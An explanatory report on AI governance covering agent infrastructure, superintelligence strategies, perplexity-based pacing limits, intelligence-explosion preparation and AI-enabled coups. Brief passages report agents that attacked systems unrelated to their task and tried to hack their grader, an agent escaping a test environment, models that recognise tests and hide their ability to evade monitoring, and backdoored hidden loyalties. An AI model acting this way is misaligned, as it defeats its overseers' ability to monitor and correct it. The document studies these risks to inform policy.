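AI agents create a different problem for enforcement because they act on websites and other systems that their developers don't run. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this to road safety. Training drivers helps, but roads also need traffic lights, emergency lanes and speed cameras. The equivalent for AI agents is agent infrastructure, which consists of shared technical systems, outside the agents, that shape what agents do and how others deal with them.

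Infrastructure for AI agents has three functions. *Attribution* links an agent's actions to a person or company, or records facts about the agent, such as which tools it may use. *Interaction* covers how agents deal with others, for instance through a separate channel for agents on a booking site or a system that lets a user step in before a purchase. *Response* covers reporting incidents and reversing an agent's actions after something goes wrong.

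Suppose someone uses an agent to make fraudulent phone calls. Under what Chan and colleagues call identity binding, a service would confirm who controls the agent and attach that identity to its calls. The authorities could look up that person when they had legal grounds, much as they can trace a car's owner from its licence plate. Everyone else, including the victim, might learn only that a real person was responsible.

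A fraudster would prefer an agent with no such link, so identity binding works best if phone companies and websites treat unidentified agents with suspicion, much as browsers warn users about insecure websites. The technical link can also fail, since people can strip identifying data from a file and sometimes remove a watermark. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identities instead, though it would then have to protect a valuable collection of private information.

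Identity binding gives a court a starting point, but even a reliable link would not settle who is to blame. If an employee's agent causes harm, the employee, the manager who reviewed its work and the company might each bear some responsibility.

Chan and colleagues don't rank these tools, but they note that some need far more cooperation than others. An identity system is useful only if other people recognise it, while a single company can benefit immediately from a way to reverse its own agents' mistakes. Engineers have begun to build some of these tools. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by South and colleagues to add credentials for agents to the protocols that websites already use for logins. It also describes an open-source program from Nvidia that governs agents while they run.

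### When better tools serve weak rules

Critics of this agenda worry that good tools could make weak rules look stronger than they are. In Illinois, for example, a more accurate test would make an audit more convincing but would not make the company's own threshold any safer.

Developers could also gain more from the research than the public does. According to Singapore AISI, doubts about reliability and security are holding back the adoption of AI agents, so work that resolves those doubts also helps companies sell agents. One respondent to the IAPS survey feared that research on forecasting new abilities, which ranked first, would help developers produce those abilities. The Consensus itself warns against "safetywashing", or using safety to justify work that does not make people safer on balance. Its example is research on supervising highly capable AI, which could encourage developers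 to build systems that people can't reliably monitor.

Reuel and colleagues accept much of this. They write that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance, that many social problems need mainly non-technical solutions, and that governments could misuse chip-monitoring tools to spy on legitimate users. But they argue that technical progress can still make governance more robust overall.

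Whether a test helps the public depends largely on who controls the tools and the results. An accurate test can expose a company's weak threshold if independent testers may publish their findings, because the public can then see what the company considers acceptable. The same test does little for the public if the results stay secret, as CAISI's assessments have since June.

The lack of tools is also only part of the problem. Singapore AISI reports that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. For sexual images of children and images made without consent, the science is comparatively mature and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it, so a legal duty would probably achieve more than another detection method. But legislators don't yet have a reliable method to require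 for models that can recognise a test, so a duty to pass one wouldn't mean much without more research.

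## Halting, racing or deterring: what states should do about superintelligence

Even a government with reliable tests would have to decide how to respond if a rival state kept building systems that failed them. That decision would matter most for superintelligence, because the first state to build it might gain an overwhelming military advantage or create something nobody could control. Some researchers want states to agree to stop. Others want one country to win the race, and still others expect rivals to hold each other back by threatening sabotage. In late 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed that developers slow down together at agreed limits.

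### MIRI's four scenarios

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, began with technical work on AI safety and turned towards policy in 2023. Two members of its Technical Governance Team, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list about 400 research questions for American national-security officials and AI governance researchers. They believe that companies may build superintelligence in the 2020s or 2030s without knowing how to control it, and that this would probably lead to human extinction. They sort most of their questions into four scenarios:

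- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and later use them.
- **US National Project.** The US government races to build advanced AI and then tries to control AI development worldwide.
- **Light-Touch.** Private companies continue to develop AI with little government intervention.
- **Threat of Sabotage.** Countries keep AI development slow by threatening to interfere with each other's projects.

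The ratings in the table are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, not measurements, of how much of each risk a scenario carries. Lock-in means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable worldwide dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
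| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The halt is rated best or joint best in every column of the table. But these ratings seem to assume the halt works, since Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving one separately, as a drawback. If some countries stopped while others secretly carried on, the risks of war and lock-in could be much higher than their ratings. The table also omits the benefits people would lose if advanced AI arrived later.

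Several assumptions in Barnett and Scher's main text are open to dispute, and they include an appendix on key points of disagreement. They assume AI will soon outperform people at most mental work, and that developers have no robust way to steer such systems. They expect governments to intervene as AI gains military and economic importance, so they don't think the Light-Touch scenario can last. They also think some technologies, especially biological weapons, are much easier to attack with than to defend against.

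The prediction about governments has held up well so far. Thirteen months after the agenda came out, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The assumption about attack and defence is harder to assess. It is the main reason Barnett and Scher doubt "defensive acceleration", which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in 2023. The strategy is to keep developing technology quickly but invest heavily in the kinds that protect people. It would bring AI's economic benefits sooner and provoke other countries less than a national project would.

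Someone who expects engineers to solve the control problem could ignore the loss-of-control column, and the halt would still look best. The comparison would then depend mostly on the ratings for war and lock-in. People who fear that an authoritarian government will build superintelligence first would dispute those ratings, because they see an American lead as protection against lock-in.

### The ability to halt

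Barnett and Scher define a halt as a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI. It would last until researchers had good reason to believe they could continue without a catastrophe, which might take decades. An off switch is the set of technical systems, laws and institutions that governments would need to start and enforce a halt, and they could build it without ever using it.

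People who oppose a halt today might still want the option in case an alarming incident changes their minds, since a monitoring system takes time to build. Some of the hardware that would help inspectors could take until the 2030s to reach enough data centres. Barnett and Scher also expect the ability to monitor and restrict AI to help against terrorism and other security threats.

Their questions about this scenario include:

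- Which chips would inspectors need to monitor after a halt began?
- How could governments make sure that known data centres were not breaking the rules?
- What should companies and governments do in the first days of an AI emergency?
- How international does a halt have to be, and how soon?
- Which means of control exist besides chips and security?

Barnett and Scher write that giving humanity the ability to halt AI development should be uncontroversial. In practice it would be controversial, because inspectors might leak a country's secrets and whoever could order a halt could threaten a rival's economy, even if no halt was ever ordered.

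A long halt would also become harder to enforce every year. Suppose that the compute needed to reach a given ability kept falling threefold a year, as it has recently. After ten years, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP would take:

10^26 ÷ 3^10 ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP

Eight H100 chips running at 30% of their peak speed could perform that many operations in about eight days, and no inspector could reliably find eight chips. The trend would probably slow during a halt, since researchers would have less money and computing power for experiments. But Barnett's study of compute caps suggests that much of the research on algorithms could continue on very few chips.

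A decades-long halt would therefore probably have to restrict research as well as chips. Barnett and Scher's questions about protecting algorithmic secrets address part of this problem. Restricting research would be difficult in an open society. A halt of a few years looks much more practical, but it would help only if researchers could make enough progress on safety in that time.

### The case for a national lead

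Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for winning the race to superintelligence in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that AI systems able to do AI research could compress many years of progress into a year or less, and that the country that got there first could overwhelm its rivals' armed forces. He thought China could catch up by stealing model weights and research secrets, so American laboratories needed far better security. He expected the US government to eventually run its own project. He also thought a comfortable American lead would make AI safer, because the leader would have time to slow down at the most dangerous stage.

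Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares much of this reasoning. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that China was several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in large numbers. He expected the critical period for building very powerful AI to fall within those years, and saw no reason to help China's AI industry during that period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible.

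Export controls are the main policy tool for keeping such a lead. Since October 2022 American companies have needed a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Chinese companies could get around the chip rules by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. To address this, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

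The rule is too new for anyone to measure its effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

A simple calculation shows why supporters of a national lead care so much about such delays. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and halve their speed, while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Chinese companies catch up after 24 months. By then the Americans have made 12 months' worth of ordinary progress, so they have gained 12 extra months for safety work. If they instead slow to three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 48 months and they make 36 months' worth of progress, so they again gain 12 months.

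In this model, a leader can gain at most as much extra time as its lead. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months, so the current lead may be too short. A rival that learns by copying the leader's models would slow down a little when the leader did, so the lead would last longer. If export controls halved the rival's speed, the leader could also work at half speed without narrowing the gap.

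This strategy puts other research questions first. According to Barnett and Scher, a national project would need to work out how to measure its lead, how to bring other AI projects under its control, and which safety research to give to AI systems once they could do it. It would also need a way to recognise when its strategy had become too dangerous. Protecting model weights and research secrets is especially important, because theft could erase a lead that took years to build.

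The strategy's main weakness is that a lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down. A government that believes the winner will dominate the world has a strong reason to keep racing, especially if it can't tell how close its rival is. Being a year ahead won't help if the leader loses control of its superintelligence. Supporters can argue that slowing down alone would give the lead to someone else. That is a good argument against stopping unilaterally, but it doesn't show that racing is safer than an agreement, and it gives rivals no reason to let the leader win.

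### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would have good reason to sabotage a competitor that was close to superintelligence. If the competitor kept control of its system, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone might die. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time.

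A state could begin by spying on a rival's AI project, then secretly corrupt its training runs through cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres or their power supplies. Since each government knows that its rivals can do this, none should expect to win by rushing. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the great powers' position. They also propose keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and investing in national strength, for example by building chip factories at home.

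Deterrence of this kind is stable only if states can see what their rivals are doing and can disrupt it. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore suggest that states make clear which projects would provoke an attack and how attacks would escalate. They also suggest building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians, and making AI projects easier for rivals to observe.

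Barnett and Scher add that this kind of deterrence requires security at AI projects to be strong enough to stop terrorists and other private groups from stealing the technology, yet weak enough for rival states to watch the projects and sabotage them. Companies that improved their security for good reasons could therefore make deterrence less stable. The national deterrence strategy that came first for importance in Gekker and colleagues' ranking could do the same, because rivals would find it harder to hold the United States back by threatening sabotage.

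The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails on timing. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack that it can usually detect, whereas under MAIM it has to strike before its rival has superintelligence, on the basis of a forecast. AI progress is gradual, and there is no agreed sign that a project has become intolerable. A state may strike too early and start a war over a system that was never a threat, or wait too long and lose its chance to stop its rival.

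Barnett and Scher therefore ask how long it would take a state to build a data centre, produce its own AI chips or reach a particular level of ability from different starting points. The answers would show how long sabotage would delay a project. If the project could recover in two months, its rival might have to attack again every two months, and each attack would risk escalation.

As algorithms improve, a dangerous project may become small enough to hide. So deterrence through sabotage is most useful as a temporary restraint while states negotiate something more reliable. Barnett and Scher suggest that credible promises to share AI's benefits, or not to attack, could help states move to an agreement that includes verification.

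### Pacing instead of pausing

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing AI development without stopping it. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. His proposal would give companies time to make their models safe and have outsiders confirm that they had done so.

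His plan has three steps, though companies and governments need not follow them strictly in order:

- Frontier companies give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
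- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In the November essay, Amodei adds an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls while seeking China's cooperation. These aims are in tension, since China would have to accept limits while the United States protected its lead, but they aren't incompatible. Amodei notes that the White House has already taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China.

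In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers pacing to a pause, because a country that halts AI progress may have to resume it later in a worse position. But he warns that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice. He expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version later if researchers don't work out the details now.

OpenAI has since suggested some of those details. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before passing a limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit should depend on whether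 people can still monitor what models do.

Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They say that OpenAI put itself at a real competitive disadvantage in September when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a test environment. But they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

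### What perplexity measures

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, makes the case for it as OpenAI's chief scientist. During pre-training, a model repeatedly estimates the probability of each possible next token. Testers can then give it new text and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

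log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the pre-training loss. Lower numbers mean better predictions, so a limit would forbid companies to go below a certain value.

OpenAI measures this on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The log-perplexities below are Pachocki's figures, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises them. The last two columns follow from the formula, assuming, as is usual, that the figures are per token. The last column gives the geometric average.

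| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

Small changes in perplexity can therefore correspond to large changes in ability. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on perplexity would also account for gains from better pre-training algorithms.

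### Why a limit on perplexity could fail

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he also described three drawbacks of using it as a limit. The Chinese outlet ifeng (凤凰网科技) reports these drawbacks in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

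His most serious objection is that perplexity doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability that Anthropic uses. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's later model o3 scores 149, also with roughly GPT-4o's loss. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137. A limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

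Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. Perplexity has improved much faster since then, so a limit would probably have more effect now. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, so the older and newer scores may not be exactly comparable.

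In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure this effect with open-weight reasoning models. At a fixed perplexity, their ability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the same held for closed models, progress that now takes 12 months would take about 23 months under a limit (16 to 34 months across the interval). Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown to expect, and is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies. Those companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning if it were one of the few ways left to improve their models.

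Kaplan considers that shift dangerous in itself, because he thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce models that depart from people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Companies could also make their scores look worse without making their models weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it would assign a probability of zero to every token containing that letter. A subtler version would also work. Suppose a company trained a model to give one token in every 200 a probability of about one in 500 million. Each of those tokens would add about 20 to the sum in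 the formula, which would raise the average by:

20 ÷ 200 = 0.1

That is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Auditors who read the training code and data would probably notice such a trick, but they would have more trouble with a company that changed its tokens or training objective for reasons that might be legitimate.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about what happens when a limit ends, because researchers would have kept discovering better algorithms that their companies weren't yet allowed to use in a larger model. Someone could steal these algorithms, or a company that broke the agreement could use them all at once and catch up quickly. They would therefore restrict research on pre-training algorithms too. Still, they think a perplexity limit with a reasonable independent referee would be better than no limit, because it would gain some time and companies could improve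 the standard later.

Alongside perplexity, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers a limit is meant to prevent, but they are harder to standardise, and a model that recognises a test could hide its ability to evade monitoring. A combination is probably safer than any single measure, provided a company must stop when *any* of them reaches its limit. If companies could choose which measure to follow, they would choose the one that restricted them least.

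Someone other than the companies would still have to set the limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei made his proposal, so a slowdown on its terms could protect its position. Independent evaluators inside the companies would help with enforcement, but they can't decide how much risk the public should accept.

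A limit that bound only American companies would also let a Chinese competitor catch up once the delay was roughly as long as the American lead. To slow down for longer without losing the lead, American companies would need China to accept a similar limit, or export controls that slowed Chinese companies by about as much.

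## Preparing for very rapid change and for the seizure of power

Limits on the pace of AI development would give governments more time, but they would still have to decide how to use it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, argues that this would be hard even if engineers could make AI systems do what people told them. Rapid technological progress could force governments to decide within a few years who commands robot armies, who owns resources in space and whether AI systems have rights. Many of these decisions would be hard to reverse, and a small group that controlled the best systems might make them for everyone else.

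In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that technology can speed up tenfold without people being able to think or negotiate ten times faster. They ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 had arrived in ten years. The Manhattan Project would take three months to produce the Hiroshima bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

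### A century of progress in a decade

The argument begins with how fast research effort grows. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The effort that AI systems could contribute grows much faster, because each year companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run them on, and better software lets the same computing power run about ten times as many equally capable systems:

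2.5 × 10 = 25 times a year

This makes little difference while AI does only a small share of the world's research. Once AI contributes as much as people do, however, total research effort would be about 13 times larger a year later:

(25 + 1.04) ÷ (1 + 1) ≈ 13

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably reach that point within two decades, and could do so within one.

Progress would speed up less than research effort, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects and calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress. A rough check gives a similar number. Human research effort growing at 4% a year increases about 50-fold in a century, which keeps technology advancing at roughly its present rate.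 Making the same progress in ten years would take at least ten times as much effort, so effort would have to grow at least 500-fold.

Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers. After that, software efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year and the computing power available to run AI systems doubles:

2.5 × 2 = 5 times a year, or about 10 million times over ten years

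That is far more than 600, and in their model it produces over 300 years' worth of progress.

This scenario doesn't need a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the better AI then finds further improvements faster. Such a loop would sustain itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubled software performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of that at roughly even. Without the loop, their scenario relies on software and computing power continuing to improve, though more slowly than today. That is a weaker assumption, but it still requires a decade of rapid gains in efficiency after training runs have stopped growing.

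Research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments that take time, such as drug trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could plan experiments much more carefully, replace some with simulations, and make rapid progress in fields such as mathematics that need few experiments. To allow for the remaining delays, they raise the required growth in effort to 10,000-fold, which their conservative scenario still exceeds a thousand times over. But the 10,000-fold figure is a judgement, and extra thinking may do little to shorten a trial that has to follow patients for years. A century of progress in mathematics and software would create different problems from a century of progress in weapons, so the average speed of progress is little help in predicting when a particular danger will arrive.

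Forethought's researchers have since examined the limits more closely, according to the summaries in its *Our research*. Toby Ord found that growth heading towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time for each round of improvement must shrink rapidly towards zero. Tom Davidson concluded that a shortage of training data would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent one.

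### Which decisions can't wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term *grand challenges* for developments whose handling could greatly change how well the future goes. They argue against concentrating on making superintelligence safe and leaving it to solve the rest, because some challenges arise before such help is available, and for others the best chance to act comes earlier. The table shows which reason they give for each challenge.

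| Grand challenge | Example | Why preparation can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems with harmful goals disempower people | Arises early |
| Destructive technologies | Engineered viruses or swarms of insect-sized armed drones | Arises early |
| Concentration of power | A leader commands a fully automated army | Both |
| Lock-in of values | A regime preserves its ideology in AI officials that never change their minds | Chance to act passes early |
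| AI agents and digital minds | Legislators decide whether AI systems that may be conscious have rights | Chance to act passes early |
| Space | One country claims most of the solar system's useful resources | Chance to act passes early |
| Competitive pressure | Countries that ignore safety grow fastest | Chance to act passes early |
| Damage to collective reasoning | AI argues persuasively for any falsehood | Arises early |

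They also include the challenges of sharing new wealth widely and dealing with developments that nobody has foreseen. They see limited value in preparing now for machines that build objects atom by atom, or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, because both will probably arrive late in the process.

Agreements to share power are the clearest example of an opportunity that passes early. While the United States and China don't know which of them will build superintelligence first, each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to share. Other opportunities arise because institutions change slowly. The last major space treaty has lasted nearly 60 years, so rules that governments agree on in the next few years could still apply when companies begin mining asteroids.

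MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building AI tools that check arguments and make forecasts, and letting civil servants use the best models. They also want agreement on what would count as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Some of their proposals would slow progress during its fastest period, for example by requiring safety tests before release. Forethought's Avi Parrack thinks the United States could probably accept a slowdown, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that advantage matters more than a lead of a few months.

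A more controversial proposal is to start the intelligence explosion sooner. If researchers found better algorithms now, AI systems would have fewer left to find in a sudden burst later. But this would also leave less time to prepare for everything else, and anyone who doubts that methods of controlling AI will be ready should prefer to wait.

### How a small group could seize power

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to be able to seize power with AI before AI systems could do it alone, since people may already control a company, an army or a government. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how people could do this in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

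Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI systems doing these jobs could be loyal to one leader. This could happen without developers intending it, for example if they trained military robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority when the two conflict. In a war scare, an army might put such robots into service before anyone fixed this.

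AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company could order its internal AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could then pass the loyalty on until it reached the systems that the company sold to the army. Researchers have already used backdoors to hide goals in simple models. Auditors might miss a more sophisticated backdoor, especially if their own AI tools were weaker than the company's.

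A few people with exclusive access to the best AI systems would have an advantage even if no army used AI. They could get expert help with an ordinary coup or secretly build an army of drones. If the army did use robots, the plotters might hack them. Rising costs could leave only one or two frontier developers, and a developer that had replaced its researchers with AI would have fewer employees who could object or inform the public. A small force may be enough to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

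Each danger makes the others worse. For example, a company head with obedient AI researchers could use them to plant hidden loyalties. The table lists the main safeguards and the dangers they address.

| Danger | What developers should do | What governments should do |
|---|---|---|
| AI staff loyal to one leader | Train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup | Divide command of military AI so that no one person controls enough of it for a coup |
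| Hidden loyalties | Let auditors examine models, training data and code; restrict what executives can change | Use AI from several independent developers to build military systems |
| Exclusive access | Disclose what internal models can do; share capabilities with several independent groups | Avoid merging frontier projects into one unless other risks require it |

Making AI reliably obedient would not remove these dangers, because someone plotting to seize power needs obedient AI. But if AI judges orders for itself and refuses too readily, it could disable a legitimate government during a constitutional crisis, when officials may disagree about which orders are legal. Sharing access could also let more people misuse a system that is good at hacking. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore propose sharing strategic advice widely but keeping more dangerous abilities under joint supervision.

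### Keeping government AI within the law

In *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026), Forethought's Stefan Torges considers AI that governments already use or may soon buy. He cites reports that American forces used Claude in the raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and in choosing targets in Iran. He worries most about its use in the armed forces, intelligence, surveillance and policing, where outsiders can see little. Government contracts often forbid AI companies from keeping usage data, so the companies may not know when officials misuse their systems.

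Torges's main example of a check that AI could remove comes from South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, when several military commanders refused orders that personally loyal AI systems would have followed. He thinks the commanders' refusal probably prevented something worse.

LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* starts from a similar hypothesis, that AI will strengthen the executive against legislatures and courts unless governments act to prevent it. For instance, presidents might rely more on emergency powers to respond to fast-moving threats, and police could automate much of their work.

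Torges proposes four kinds of work:

- **Rules for use.** Congress could limit how many autonomous weapons one person may command, and require several officials to approve their use. Only a Defense Department directive governs these weapons now, and the department could withdraw it at any time.
- **Oversight.** Agencies could log how they use AI and send automatic warnings of suspicious activity to courts or congressional committees. Congress could let whistleblowers in national security bring their concerns to it directly.
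- **Design.** Developers could specify and test how their models should behave in government, including whether they follow the law when an official tells them not to.
- **Civil society.** Watchdogs could track government purchases of AI, and researchers at AI companies could jointly refuse certain kinds of work.

These proposals are more immediately useful than much of the wider work on coups because they concern existing systems and laws. Congress passes defence and intelligence bills every year, so supporters have regular chances to add safeguards. Torges accepts that some rules would slow the government's adoption of AI, and he favours rules that would do little to weaken a democracy against foreign rivals.

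### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control of their societies without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Citizens can vote, strike and choose what to buy, but they also have influence because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did this work better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to act on what people wanted.

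In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. If AI took over most work, people would earn less, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. AI-generated culture could spread because other AI systems favoured it, even if it harmed people. Governments funded by taxes on AI companies could become like oil states, which are often less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on citizens for revenue.

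Kulveit and colleagues point out that if governments made up for lost wages by taxing AI profits and sharing out the money, people would come to depend on the state just as it came to depend less on them. This could happen without any AI system disobeying. Companies and countries that insisted on keeping people in charge might lose to competitors that didn't.

The comparison with oil states is useful but doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when the state no longer depends on taxpayers, though Norway still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers.

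*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises another assumption in such scenarios, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. A society in serious economic or political trouble might stop paying for new data centres, or voters might force a change while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition makes it hard for any one country to stop, and that the economy may look healthy for much of the decline in human influence.

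Governments can at least watch for this process. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws. Researchers would still have to distinguish useful help from a loss of control. For example, a minister who asks an AI system for advice may be using it to understand a policy better, or may be letting it make the decision.

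Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. Dividing power among several people, which helps prevent coups, would not stop them all from handing decisions to AI. Some measures could reduce one risk while increasing another. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that giving AI systems legal rights might reduce their incentive to rebel, but it might also speed up the transfer of influence to them.

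### What a developer can learn by studying itself

Governments would find it easier to prepare for an intelligence explosion if they could see one beginning. The best data are inside AI companies, and one of those companies has built a research agenda around them. Anthropic (2026) published *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* on 7 May, with four areas:

- **Economic diffusion** covers who adopts AI, how it affects jobs and growth, and how to share the gains.
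- **Threats and resilience** covers whether AI favours attackers, and how societies can build defences quickly enough.
- **AI systems in the wild** covers how AI changes people's beliefs and reasoning, and how to govern AI agents.
- **AI-driven R&D** covers AI systems that do scientific research, including research that improves AI.

The questions on AI R&D automation are the most distinctive. The first is how people can see and control what happens when AI systems develop other AI systems. The Institute also wants to know what telemetry data would show how fast AI research is moving overall, and which measurements could serve as a warning that AI was starting to improve itself. Without such data, nobody could tell when AI had taken over half of researchers' work, the sign that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested.

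The Institute also asks how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion that would test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments. The drill could reveal, for example, that a board would learn of a sudden advance too late to act, or that two agencies each expected the other to respond.

The Institute also asks at which points people could intervene to slow an explosion, and whether companies or governments should hold that power. As a partial answer, the think tank IFP (Institute for Progress) has suggested that experts decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. If a company crossed one of the thresholds they set, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research, or to making existing AI more widely useful.

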